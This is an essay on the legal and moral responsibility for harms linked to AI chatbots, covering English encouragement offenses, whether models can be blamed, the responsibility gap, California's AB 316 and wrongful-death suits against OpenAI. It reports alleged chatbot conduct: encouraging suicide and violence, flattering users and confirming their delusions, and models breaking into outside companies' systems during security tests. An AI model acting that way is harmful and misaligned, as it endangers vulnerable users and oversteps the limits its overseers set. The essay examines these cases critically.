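Calls for reform tend to treat violence and suicide together. On 3 December 2026, according to AsiaOne, twenty-one American prosecutors belonging to Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies, saying that chatbots had in some cases encouraged users to pull the trigger. Their three examples were the Tumbler Ridge attack and two suicides, one by a boy of fourteen. It makes sense to consider these cases together when designing safeguards, but a prosecutor would need a different law to bring charges over the suicides.

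### English offenses that need no completed harm

English law now punishes encouragement whether or not it works. Under section 2 of the Suicide Act, as amended by Parliament in 2009, a person commits an offense if he does something capable of encouraging or assisting suicide and intends it to have that effect, even if nobody dies or attempts suicide. He needn't know whom he is addressing, so the offense covers someone who posts messages for strangers to find. The maximum sentence is fourteen years, and only the Director of Public Prosecutions can authorize a case. The Online Safety Act 2023 created a similar offense for encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, with a maximum sentence of five years.

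For other crimes, the Serious Crime Act 2007 replaced the old offense of incitement with three new ones. Section 44 covers a person who does something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime and intends to encourage or assist it. Section 45 requires only that he believe the crime will be committed and that his act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 covers a person who believes his act will help with one of several crimes but doesn't know which. A person can be guilty of any of these offenses even if the other person never does anything. A defendant can escape conviction by proving that he acted reasonably in the circumstances as he knew or reasonably believed them to be.

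These offenses fit Mia's position better. Her guilt no longer depends on whether Dan commits the crime, and no jury has to guess what he would have done without her. The words "capable of encouraging" resemble Kadish's test of whether a contribution could have mattered, but the prosecutor doesn't need to show that a principal committed a crime. The drawback is that the law can punish people for talk that led to nothing, so it matters that they meant what they said or knew how the listener would use it.

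A person who had sent Jaswant Singh Chail the messages he got from his chatbot, Sarai, would face a real risk of conviction under section 45 of the Serious Crime Act 2007. If they believed Chail when he said he was an assassin and reassured him as Sarai did, they could be guilty even though he never fired the crossbow, and even if a jury doubted that they wanted the Queen dead. They would be innocent if they thought it was all a game.

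Prosecuting the company behind Replika would raise the same difficulty as in Florida. Section 45 requires a belief that the crime will happen, and a general awareness that some user might be planning one is not enough. A prosecutor would have great trouble proving that belief unless someone senior at the company had read Chail's messages and taken them seriously.

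## Whether the model itself can be blamed

The section 45 offense depends on what the speaker believed, but the speaker who reassured Jaswant Singh Chail was a chatbot. If a chatbot can believe that a user is an assassin, the software might have the mental element that prosecutors can't find in any employee, and it would make sense to ask whether the software is to blame.

### What blame requires

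Suppose Priya tells a furious friend to go and hit his landlord, and he does. Most people would blame her, but not if she was talking in her sleep, was three years old, or thought they were rehearsing a play. These excuses reflect conditions that most accounts of blame share. Priya has to understand what she is recommending, control what she says, and be able to respond to reasons, so that hearing about the landlord's weak heart could stop her. She also has to be able to answer for her words afterwards, by defending them or apologizing.

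Many people would also say that an agent must be conscious to be blamed. If so, we couldn't settle whether a model can be blamed, because there is no agreed way to test it for consciousness. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a being could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality without conscious experience. If that is right, consciousness may matter less to whether we can blame something than to whether there is any point in punishing it.

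### Testing current models

Current models can at least make moral judgments that resemble ours. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked people and language models the same questions about patients who had harmed their health by drinking, smoking, taking drugs or eating badly. Both gave similar answers about whether a patient was responsible for the behavior. Models built to reason before answering also matched people on whether the patient was responsible for the disease, while other models were more lenient. But the models didn't act on these judgments. That might mean they don't understand what responsibility is for, or only that their developers trained them not to deny care to the sick. A doctor can likewise understand responsibility, think a smoker brought on his own illness, and still treat him.

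Skeptics think a model's good answers prove little about whether it understands what it says. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints and has no stable one of its own. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) compares a model with a thermometer that shows 22 degrees. The reading represents the temperature only to the people who use or design the thermometer. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading is broken, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks a model's words likewise mean something only to us, because training teaches the model statistical patterns in language and not what the language is about.

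This argument infers too quickly what a trained model contains from how developers train it. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) cites the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who point out that accurate beliefs about the world might be very useful for predicting text. Training a model to predict text could therefore produce internal states that work as beliefs. List also cites experiments in which researchers found parts of a model that reliably tracked where places are and when events happened. Keshet's account also leaves out the later training on rated replies. None of this shows that GPT-4o understood that a boy was in danger. To find out, researchers would have to study the model rather than rely on an analogy with a thermometer.

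A model may control its replies even though they come from arithmetic, with some randomness in how it selects each fragment of text. Keshet is right that a random selection isn't a choice, but List's argument doesn't rely on randomness. When someone raises an arm to vote, neurons fire, but the person's intention to vote yes is the more useful explanation. Without that intention the arm would have stayed down, and with it the arm would have gone up even if the circumstances had been slightly different. By the same test, a model controls its replies if something like a goal explains them better than the arithmetic does. List thinks a chess computer fails this test, because its mechanism explains its moves just as well as a goal would. A sycophantic chatbot is a better candidate, because its tendency to please predicts much of what it will write, and nobody could make those predictions by following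 the arithmetic.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm, quoted by List, objects that AI systems don't act on their own, because people start, supervise and manage what they do. But a doctor who gives advice only when patients ask is still responsible for it, and no employee supervises each of a chatbot's replies.

The conversations in the court cases are stronger evidence that chatbots respond poorly to reasons. Sarai sometimes restrained Chail and sometimes encouraged him. If Google and Jonathan Gavalas's father are both right, Gemini was just as inconsistent with Gavalas. The reasons for keeping these men alive didn't change from one reply to the next. A friend who wavered like this would seem not to care or not to understand what was happening.

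Semler concluded in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis finished in January 2025, that existing systems had only minimal moral competence. Models have improved greatly since then, so that conclusion needs testing again. Keshet expects no improvement from models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because they only generate more text and select among the results by likelihood, consistency or some outside score. But people too are made of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called "mindless robots", meaning cells, and a description of human deliberation in terms of neurons would sound just as empty.

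Chatbots do worst at answering for their actions. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that a chatbot produces apologies because it echoes what people say, and that it probably isn't the kind of agent that can apologize. An apology normally includes a promise to do better, which a chatbot is badly placed to keep because its conversation with the next user may contain no record of the promise. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) raises a similar problem with punishment. People fear punishment and remember it, but an engineer can switch off a system's response to incentives or delete its memory. It is also unclear what entity would have to answer, since the program that replied to Adam Raine was replying to many other people at the same time.

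### Tool, wrongdoer or culprit

Keshet concludes that responsibility "remains with human designers, deployers, users, and institutions". On this view, blame requires an agent that takes on commitments and recognizes its acts as its own, and a model does neither. We can still call a reply false or appalling, just as we can call a bridge badly built. But even if Keshet is right that the model isn't to blame, it doesn't follow that anyone else is. When a well-made ladder breaks because of a flaw nobody could have detected, the fall may be nobody's fault.

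In 2004, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a middle position called "mind-less morality". They hold that a program that interacts with its surroundings and adapts to them can be a moral agent, accountable for what it does, without having a mind or being responsible. Semler distinguishes agents who can act wrongly from those we can also hold responsible. A four-year-old who shoves his baby sister does something wrong, but few people would blame him as they would an adult. Semler thinks AI systems could in principle act wrongly and even be responsible, but that existing ones can't do either because they have no mental states and so can't act intentionally.

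The middle position would let a parent say that a chatbot wronged her son, which is a graver charge than calling it defective, without supposing that it deserves to suffer. Its practical implications are much the same as those of Keshet's view. Under either, the company should withdraw or retrain the model, and anyone looking for somebody to blame has to choose a person or a firm.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that some current or near-future AI systems can be blameworthy in one everyday sense. They imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He drives over a man lying in a dark, narrow lane because nobody is watching and stopping would take time. We would call Travis ruthless and disapprove of what he did, even if we hadn't decided whether he deserved punishment. Altehenger and colleagues think an AI system's conduct can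 show the same lack of good will. People can blame the system without getting angry or penalizing it. Blame lets them protest, show which values they hold, and start a discussion with others about what went wrong, even if the system can't take part.

A chatbot would resemble Travis if its developers had trained it to win approval and it gave no weight to the user's life. The chatbots in the lawsuits are hard to describe that way, because by the plaintiffs' own account ChatGPT at first urged Raine to seek support. Its behavior was too inconsistent to call ruthless. Blaming the chatbot also risks drawing attention away from the company that trained it.

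List claims less than Altehenger and colleagues. List thinks a system has free will if it has goals, options and control over its actions, but that responsibility also requires moral thinking, which other animals largely lack. AI systems may eventually be candidates for responsibility. List thinks corporations, which would include AI companies, arguably have free will already because they pursue goals, choose among options and control what they do. Unlike a chatbot, they can also explain themselves, pay compensation and change their behavior.

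The chatbots of 2025 were probably not blameworthy in any sense that would reduce the blame on people. The best evidence is that they were inconsistent and couldn't answer for what they had said. Engineers could reduce both failings, for example by giving a model a more stable character and a lasting memory of its mistakes, so this may not be true of later systems.

### Whether a chatbot can urge anyone to do anything

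Philosophers of language distinguish what a speaker does in saying something from the effects of saying it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) uses the example of asking someone to pass the salt. You have made a request whether or not they pass it. Similarly, Mia urges Dan to burn down his rival's shop as soon as she speaks, but she persuades him only if he decides to do it. The crime of encouragement usually depends on the urging and the speaker's intent, as does American incitement law. If a chatbot can't urge anyone, nobody encouraged Chail in that sense, however much the replies affected him.

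Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless, drawing on three theories of language. On the first, a word refers to a thing only if the speaker has the right causal or social connection to it, which chatbots lack. On the second, speech has meaning because the speaker intends to communicate something. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* also bases its argument on this theory. On the third, to speak is to follow conventions that one could have broken. A driver who keeps left is following a convention because they could do otherwise, but a heart that pumps is not.

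People do learn things from chatbots, though, and Mallory explains this with Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. An actor can stab Caesar with a banana if the audience imagines that it is a dagger, whatever the banana farmer intended. Similarly, users treat the text on screen as the speech of a character. Make-believe can also convey facts about the real world, as when someone finds the town of Crotone by imagining Italy as a boot and looking at its arch. On this view, ChatGPT told Stein-Erik Soelberg that his mother was spying on him only within the make-believe, and nobody actually told him anything.

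Other philosophers think chatbots can perform at least some speech acts. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne as suggesting that chatbots may be able to make assertions. Mallory's 2023 theory covers only the chatbots that existed then, and Mallory allows that later systems might have intentions. If List is right that some models now have something like goals, the argument from intention is already weaker.

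A more practical objection is that the effect on the user is real. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) accepts that people generally engage with chatbots as fictional characters. It quotes a woman called Ayrin, who had ChatGPT play her boyfriend and said she didn't believe he was real, but "the effects that he has on my life are real". The title alludes to Goethe's novel about a young man who kills himself. After the novel was published, people reported more suicides among young men. Unlike a novel, which ends and is the same for every reader, a chatbot's story can continue all day, include details of the user's own life and appear in a window that looks like a chat with a friend. The paper calls this "leaky" fiction, because companies have designed it in ways that make it harder to separate from reality.

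The make-believe theory also fits the users in the lawsuits least well. Voinea and colleagues explain that to take part in a game, a person has to consider himself subject to its rules. If the complaint is accurate, Gavalas thought his missions were real, so he wasn't playing. Mallory concedes that some users are deluded and argues only that most aren't. The theory could be right about ordinary conversations but help little with the few that end in a death.

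Even if nobody speaks through a chatbot, somebody may be responsible for its words. Suppose a storm carries an old sign reading "Ice safe" to the edge of a pond. Ben reads it, walks out and falls in. Nobody has told him the ice is safe, so no careless adviser is to blame. But the park keeper is at fault if she noticed the sign that morning and left it there.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes no human may be responsible either. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. Manufacturers normally answer for their products because they control how the products work. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that its manufacturer neither chose nor could have predicted. Blaming the manufacturer then seems unfair, and the machine can't take the blame instead. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes Matthias as writing that "nobody has enough control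 over the machine's actions". According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he argues that society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

One reply is that the maker is responsible because of its earlier choices. Porter, in a thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, traces responsibility to the people who chose to give the system a task, even though they later lost control of it and didn't know what it was doing. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) traces it to the choice of the objective function, the formula that defines what training rewards. It calls this choice "the founding intentional act" and compares it with parents' choice of a child's language and values. It also assigns responsibility to later decisions, such as a designer's decision to remove a chatbot's memory between messages and release it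 without safeguards.

This reply works well for sycophancy, which comes from the developers' choice of what to reward, but less well for a rare failure that nobody had reason to expect. *The Start Button Problem* bases human responsibility on who starts the computation. That seems to put responsibility on the wrong party here, since the user starts each reply by sending a message.

Earlier choices also don't justify every kind of blame. A manager who approved an agreeable chatbot may have been careless or even reckless, but she didn't urge anyone to die. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), which surveys the replies to Matthias, credits the philosopher John Danaher with the idea of a retribution gap, in which people want to punish a wrongdoer but nobody involved deserves the punishment they have in mind. Uthmeier's remark about murder charges expresses this frustration. If nobody at OpenAI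 is a murderer, convicting someone there of murder wouldn't close the gap, because that person would deserve less punishment.

Another reply is to assign duties without first finding anyone to blame. A woman whose dog bites a visitor may owe him an apology and the cost of his treatment, even if she had trained the dog well and it had never bitten before. Goetze, a philosopher listed in *The Accountability Horizon*, calls this vicarious responsibility and bases it on how closely people are entangled with what their creations do. Daniel Tigard emphasizes responsibility for putting things right in future. Some philosophers conclude that existing institutions can handle the gap and that it is not a serious problem.

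Duties without blame aren't enough if a family wants someone to admit having done wrong, because a company can pay compensation without admitting anything. But they suit the cases that worried Matthias, where everyone took reasonable care, and they give companies a reason to keep looking for faults after release. The responsibility gap in the chatbot cases may also be fairly small. Voinea and colleagues argue that a company can foresee some general kinds of harm and change the product when they appear, even though it can't predict each sentence its chatbot will produce.

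### How the law avoids the question

Judges and legislators have mostly worked without a theory of whether an AI can be blamed. In 2026 Amazon tried to stop Perplexity, an AI company, from letting its software shop on Amazon's website for users. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. A district court sided with Amazon in March, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision on 4 August (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

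The appeals court held that the software, called the Assistant, couldn't access anything in the legal sense, because "whoever" means a person and the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges cited the statute book and a dictionary, and didn't need to consider whether the Assistant understood what it was doing. According to the opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction and holds* (2026), the Assistant also "cannot operate wholly independently", because it sends pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back. The court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon.

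This reasoning would apply poorly to the chatbot deaths. A shopper who sends software to buy toilet paper has decided what it should do, so it is natural to treat the purchase as hers. Adam Raine was also a user, but his parents allege that the software influenced him, and he is the one who died. The court said it was not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims, which cover wrongful death.

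The hacking law may also leave a gap. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might.* (2026) reports a general consensus that criminal charges were unlikely, in part because the law requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. Masnick contrasts this with the case of Robert Morris, who was convicted after he released a self-copying program that disabled part of the internet in 1988. Morris wrote and released the program himself, with no user in between. Even without criminal intent, people are morally responsible for how they set up tests, and in Anthropic's case a configuration error had connected the tests to the real world.

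California has dealt with the gap more directly by banning one defense. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The rule, enacted through the bill AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, mentioned cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide" in her office's announcement, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts says some AI developers had already tried the defense.

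Under AB 316, defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, point to the fault of others. OpenAI could still argue that a user chose freely, or that it had no reason to expect what he did. The California Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill alongside the state's ordinary negligence rule, under which people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of care, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on himself. A family suing for negligence would still lose if a jury found that the company had taken proper care, even though the company could no longer blame the chatbot.

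## What the company answers for

California's AB 316 stops a company from blaming its chatbot, but it leaves open how much care the company owed. Voinea and colleagues apply an ordinary duty of care, under which people are responsible for a harm, even an unintended one, if they failed to reduce a risk that a reasonably prudent person in their position could have foreseen and reduced. A landlord who leaves a stair broken for months is to blame when a tenant falls, even though he meant no harm and didn't know who would fall or when.

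A chatbot company can object that it has much less control than the landlord. He knows exactly what is wrong with the stair, whereas nobody at OpenAI knows what ChatGPT will write next.

### Novels, video games and chatbots

Voinea and colleagues respond by comparing chatbots with novels and video games, starting with the creator's control over the content. Goethe chose every word of his novel about Werther, but he couldn't change the copies people had bought or decide how they read them. A game studio writes the rules and the story, lets players act within them, and can alter the game after release. A chatbot company chooses the chatbot's starting personality and limits what it will discuss, and it can change both after release, but it doesn't write any of the replies.

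Novels, games and chatbots also differ in how much the fiction adapts to its audience, how much the audience does, and when the experience ends. A novel stays fixed, a game varies somewhat with the player's choices, and a chatbot's story changes with each message. Readers interpret what the author wrote, players choose among moves the studio allowed for, and chatbot users help write the story. A novel has chapters and a last page, where a reader can stop and think. Most games have levels or missions, though online worlds such as World of Warcraft continue while the player sleeps. A chatbot is available at any time, and a conversation with it has no natural end.

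Although the chatbot company decides the least of the three creators about what its audience reads, Voinea and colleagues conclude that it has more responsibility than a novelist, because it can detect harm and intervene in ways that Goethe could not. Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, uses data on players' behavior to find abuse and intervene automatically. A chatbot company receives every message, so its software can look for patterns such as replies that encourage self-harm. The company can then change the chatbot, as Replika did when it noticed that its chatbots were sexually harassing users and updated them to reduce erotic role-play.

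Control over each sentence is therefore a poor measure of responsibility. The manager of a public pool doesn't control how the swimmers move, but he decides how deep the water is and whether to hire a lifeguard, and he can watch the whole pool.

A chatbot company also makes some dangers more likely. Voinea and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that writes, "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday." This plays on the obligations people feel toward one another, and memory and simulated empathy have a similar effect. A company that builds a product to seem like a person can expect some users to treat it as one. Voinea and colleagues presume that companies design chatbots this way for commercial reasons. That is plausible, but proving it about a particular company would require internal documents.

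If the ability to monitor users creates responsibility, a company should not escape it by choosing not to look. A prudent person looks where there is reason to expect danger, and the design of a companion chatbot is reason enough to expect that some users will come to depend on it. But software often misreads sarcasm, idioms and context, so it would be unfair to blame a company equally for everything it missed. Missing a boy who writes plainly about suicide for months deserves more blame than missing a man who asks a few sensible questions, because the boy is easier to notice.

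### From a kind of harm to one death

Foreseeing a kind of harm isn't enough to make a company responsible for it. If it were, every large business would have to answer for whatever its customers did. OpenAI could foresee that some of its hundreds of millions of users would be suicidal and that a few would be planning violence, but any company with that many customers can foresee almost any kind of harm. A chain of hardware stores knows that somebody will eventually stab someone with one of its knives, and nobody holds it responsible.

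Voinea and colleagues avoid this result by asking whether the company took reasonable steps against risks it could manage, rather than whether it prevented every bad outcome. Even a company that failed to take such steps isn't responsible for every death that follows. If a ferry company carries no life jackets and a passenger falls overboard and drowns, the company is to blame, although it couldn't have known who would fall. If another passenger dies of a heart attack on deck, the company is just as careless but isn't to blame for the death, because life jackets don't prevent heart attacks. It also isn't to blame for a drowning if the passenger would have refused to wear a life jacket. The company is responsible for a harm only if the missing precaution guards against that kind of harm and had a real chance of preventing it.

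Adam Raine's death is the kind of harm that safeguards for suicidal users exist to prevent, so OpenAI didn't need to foresee him in particular. Suzanne Adams's death is a harder case. A company that trains a model to be agreeable can foresee that the model will confirm some users' delusions, but whether it can foresee a killing depends on how broadly we describe the danger. "Violence by someone whose delusion the chatbot confirmed" includes her death, but "a man killing his mother in Greenwich" is too specific for anyone to have foreseen. Courts usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, because otherwise no one would ever be at fault for an unusual accident. But a judge or jury still has considerable freedom in deciding how broadly to describe the harm.

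The dates also matter, because a company learns from earlier harm. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, so the danger to teenagers was public knowledge six months before Raine died. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in late April 2025, after Raine's death and the Florida State shooting but more than three months before Soelberg killed his mother. The company acknowledged that the update had made the model too flattering.

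Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports his father's allegations that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, romanticized the deaths of ancient Stoics, and did not end the conversation when the boy asked whether he should kill himself. If the allegations are true, this failure is harder to excuse than it would have been in early 2025, because OpenAI had been defending the Raine suit for almost eight months when Mathias died.

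Sometimes a company is warned about a particular person, so it doesn't have to predict the danger from general patterns. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying she was in immediate danger from a former boyfriend who would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI said it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the company had refused to act for months. If he is right, OpenAI knew much more about this danger than fault requires.

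Voinea and colleagues think that if grave harms such as deaths keep recurring despite a company's serious efforts to improve its model, the responsible choice may be to delay the chatbot, restrict it or take it off the market. That depends on how much good it does and whether safer alternatives exist. A company that says nobody knows how to make its chatbot safer therefore still has to justify selling it.

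### Negligence, defective design and failure to warn

The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims. Four accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT badly and failing to warn about its dangers. Each accusation is made once as negligence and once under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. A fifth claim relies on California's law against unfair business practices. The remaining two are for wrongful death, which covers what the parents lost, and "survival", which lets them pursue the case their son could have brought had he lived.

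To prove negligence, a plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. The evidence is mostly about the company's conduct, such as how it tested the model and which warnings it ignored. Edelson told Fortune (2025) that the Raine trial would be about whether OpenAI "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to beat competitors. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it tested the model as carefully as anyone could reasonably expect at the time.

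Ayanian explains in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that, under California law, a company's conduct counts as a cause of harm if it was a "substantial factor" in it. It needn't have been the only cause, but a remote or trivial contribution isn't enough. This standard helps a family when several influences encouraged the same belief, as with the man whose online forum and chatbot both told him that his neighbors were poisoning him. The family would still need evidence from the conversation that the chatbot's words had a real influence on the person who died.

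In a design defect claim, the court examines the product rather than its maker's conduct. *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California Supreme Court decision, gave plaintiffs two ways to prove such a claim. The first is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Soelberg's estate uses this test when it argues that a reasonable consumer wouldn't expect a chatbot to "validate a user's paranoid delusions", as quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The second is to show that the design caused the injury, after which the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers.

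OpenAI could find that difficult to prove. In their petition, filed with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs object to ChatGPT's memory, humanlike manner, flattery, efforts to prolong conversations and constant availability. Most of these features also help people. With memory, a user doesn't have to explain her illness again every morning, and a chatbot that is always available may be the only company a lonely man has. A jury would have to weigh small benefits to a vast number of people against a few deaths. That is easier for flattery than for memory, because flattery does users much less good.

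A plaintiff has a stronger case if they can point to a safer design that the company could have used. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), design law already considers a product's warnings, default settings, safeguards and foreseeable misuse, as well as alternative designs. The Raines have a good candidate. They allege, according to Bloomberg Government, that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. This suggests that OpenAI could have blocked more than it did. But despair is harder to recognize than a song lyric, and cutting off a suicidal boy could make him feel abandoned.

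To prove failure to warn, a plaintiff must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger that users wouldn't recognize, that it didn't warn them adequately, and that an adequate warning would have made a difference. The last point is hard to prove. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a banner about flattery did little to reduce the chatbot's influence, and a man with Soelberg's delusions might have seen a warning as part of the conspiracy. A warning to parents might have done more. Raine and Habib both started using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and Habib's father told The San Francisco Focal that the family had never worried about it. A parent who knew of the danger could have asked to see the conversations.

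### Product or service

Strict liability normally applies only to products. OpenAI argues in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal, and Ayanian notes that courts have typically treated software as one. The argument has some force, because ChatGPT is intangible and no two users get the same conversation. But OpenAI supplies the same model to everyone, as a carmaker supplies the same car. Courts adopted strict liability partly because a manufacturer can find defects that its customers can't and can spread the cost of injuries across all its sales, and both reasons apply to a chatbot.

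A federal judge allowed product claims against Character.AI only where they concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. This distinction works well enough for claims about age checks or missing parental controls. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it is a defect in the model that users encounter only as words.

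The families could lose this argument and still win their cases. In 2023 a Los Angeles judge held that social media platforms weren't products, but she let young people's negligence claims against the companies go ahead. Calling ChatGPT a service could also create new trouble for OpenAI. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes a suit in which the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT practiced law without a license while helping someone conduct a lawsuit. Soelberg's estate similarly accuses OpenAI of practicing psychology without a license. A court that accepted the comparison might hold OpenAI to a professional's standard of care. But OpenAI would have a good reply if it never offered ChatGPT as therapy, since people also confide in bartenders, who aren't held to a psychologist's standard.

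### When the user's act breaks the chain

American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that relieves a merely careless defendant of liability. There are two main exceptions. One applies if the defendant's wrongful act caused a mental condition in which the person who died couldn't resist the impulse to die, as a California appeals court explained in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). The other applies if the defendant had a special duty to look after that person, as a psychiatric hospital does for its patients.

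The plaintiffs' descriptions of what ChatGPT did to its users therefore matter a great deal. Hagens Berman, the firm representing Soelberg's estate, says ChatGPT "created and expanded on a delusional world" that he was "more than ready to believe". The first half supports the exception for a mental condition that the defendant produced. In the second half, the firm admits that he was already vulnerable, and OpenAI will surely use that admission.

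OpenAI also has a helpful precedent on duty. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counseled him. The California Supreme Court held that counselors who weren't therapists had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. It seems odd to impose such a duty on a software company when pastors who knew the man personally had none. But that ruling mainly concerned a failure to do enough to help, while the Raines allege that ChatGPT actively made their son's situation worse. A person who has no duty to help someone can still be liable for harming them.

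If the user commits a crime against someone else, the crime usually breaks the chain of causation, unless the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) shows how a company can be liable for what its audience does. A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to catch him, and one forced another car off the road, killing the driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had made reckless driving foreseeable. The station was liable even though it didn't know the teenagers and they had been reckless themselves.

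Suzanne Adams was a bystander, like the driver who was killed, and her estate can argue that OpenAI created the danger to her by training its model to agree with people like her son. The comparison is weaker for the Florida State shooting because the radio station paid its listeners to hurry, while ChatGPT, if OpenAI describes its answers correctly, only gave facts to a man who asked for them.

### OpenAI's answer to Adam Raine's parents

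OpenAI responded to the Raines in a November 2025 court filing. It called their son's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of his chat history shows ChatGPT didn't cause it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Raine had told the chatbot that he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. If so, his parents have to show that ChatGPT made a difference to someone already in serious danger, which is much harder than comparing a healthy boy before ChatGPT with a suicidal one afterwards.

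His parents can reply that he had lived with those thoughts for years, so something must have changed in his last months. The law also generally holds defendants responsible for the harm they cause even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. A driver who carelessly kills a frail man can't avoid liability by arguing that a stronger man would have lived. And because Raine described his history to ChatGPT, the evidence of his vulnerability also shows that OpenAI's system had received that information. A company has more reason to take care with a user who repeatedly tells its product that he is suicidal.

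OpenAI also says that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. This is its best point, because it suggests that the company had built a safeguard that kept working. We would give a friend who had urged him to get help 100 times a lot of credit, even if the friend had also said some foolish things. The repeated urging also makes it hard to argue that OpenAI did not care whether its users lived.

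But good advice doesn't cancel bad advice. A doctor who tells a patient 100 times to stop drinking and then buys him a bottle is still to blame for buying it. Ayanian reports that, according to the complaint, when Raine worried that his parents would blame themselves, ChatGPT told him he didn't owe them survival. The referrals may also show how often the system detected the danger. Daily Journal reports that Raine's conversations moved from homework to suicidal thoughts in the last seven months of his life. Over that period, 100 referrals would be about one every two days. After a few weeks, it should have been clear that referrals alone weren't working. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety.

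When the referrals came and what ChatGPT wrote next therefore matter more than the total. The earlier referrals would do little to excuse OpenAI if ChatGPT stopped urging him to get help in his last weeks, but they would help its defense considerably if ChatGPT was still urging him to get help on the final night.

OpenAI's remaining defense is that Raine broke its rules. Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that the company accused him of misusing ChatGPT, violating its terms of service and ignoring its requests to seek help. The terms required users under eighteen to have a parent's permission and prohibited using the chatbot for self-harm. A company can't supervise everyone it serves, so it has to be able to rely on rules to some extent. If a customer removes the guard from a saw and cuts himself, the manufacturer has a good defense, particularly if it couldn't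 reasonably have foreseen that.

This is the weakest of OpenAI's arguments. Design law requires manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and a company can easily foresee that a suicidal teenager will talk about suicide with a sympathetic chatbot. A rule against self-harm doesn't protect someone who has stopped caring about his own life. Minors in California can also generally cancel contracts, so a sixteen-year-old's agreement to the terms is a poor basis for limiting the company's liability. Edelson replied publicly that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to work.

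### OpenAI's answer in the Florida State suit

According to Law360, OpenAI argues in the Florida State suit that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. Both arguments are much stronger than the one about Raine's terms of service. People generally have no duty to control a stranger or warn others about him, and a company can't warn anyone about a plan it doesn't know of. If nobody at OpenAI had read Phoenix Ikner's messages, the company had no more actual knowledge of his plan than a telephone company has of its callers' plans. Someone who had read only his practical questions might still have found nothing to report.

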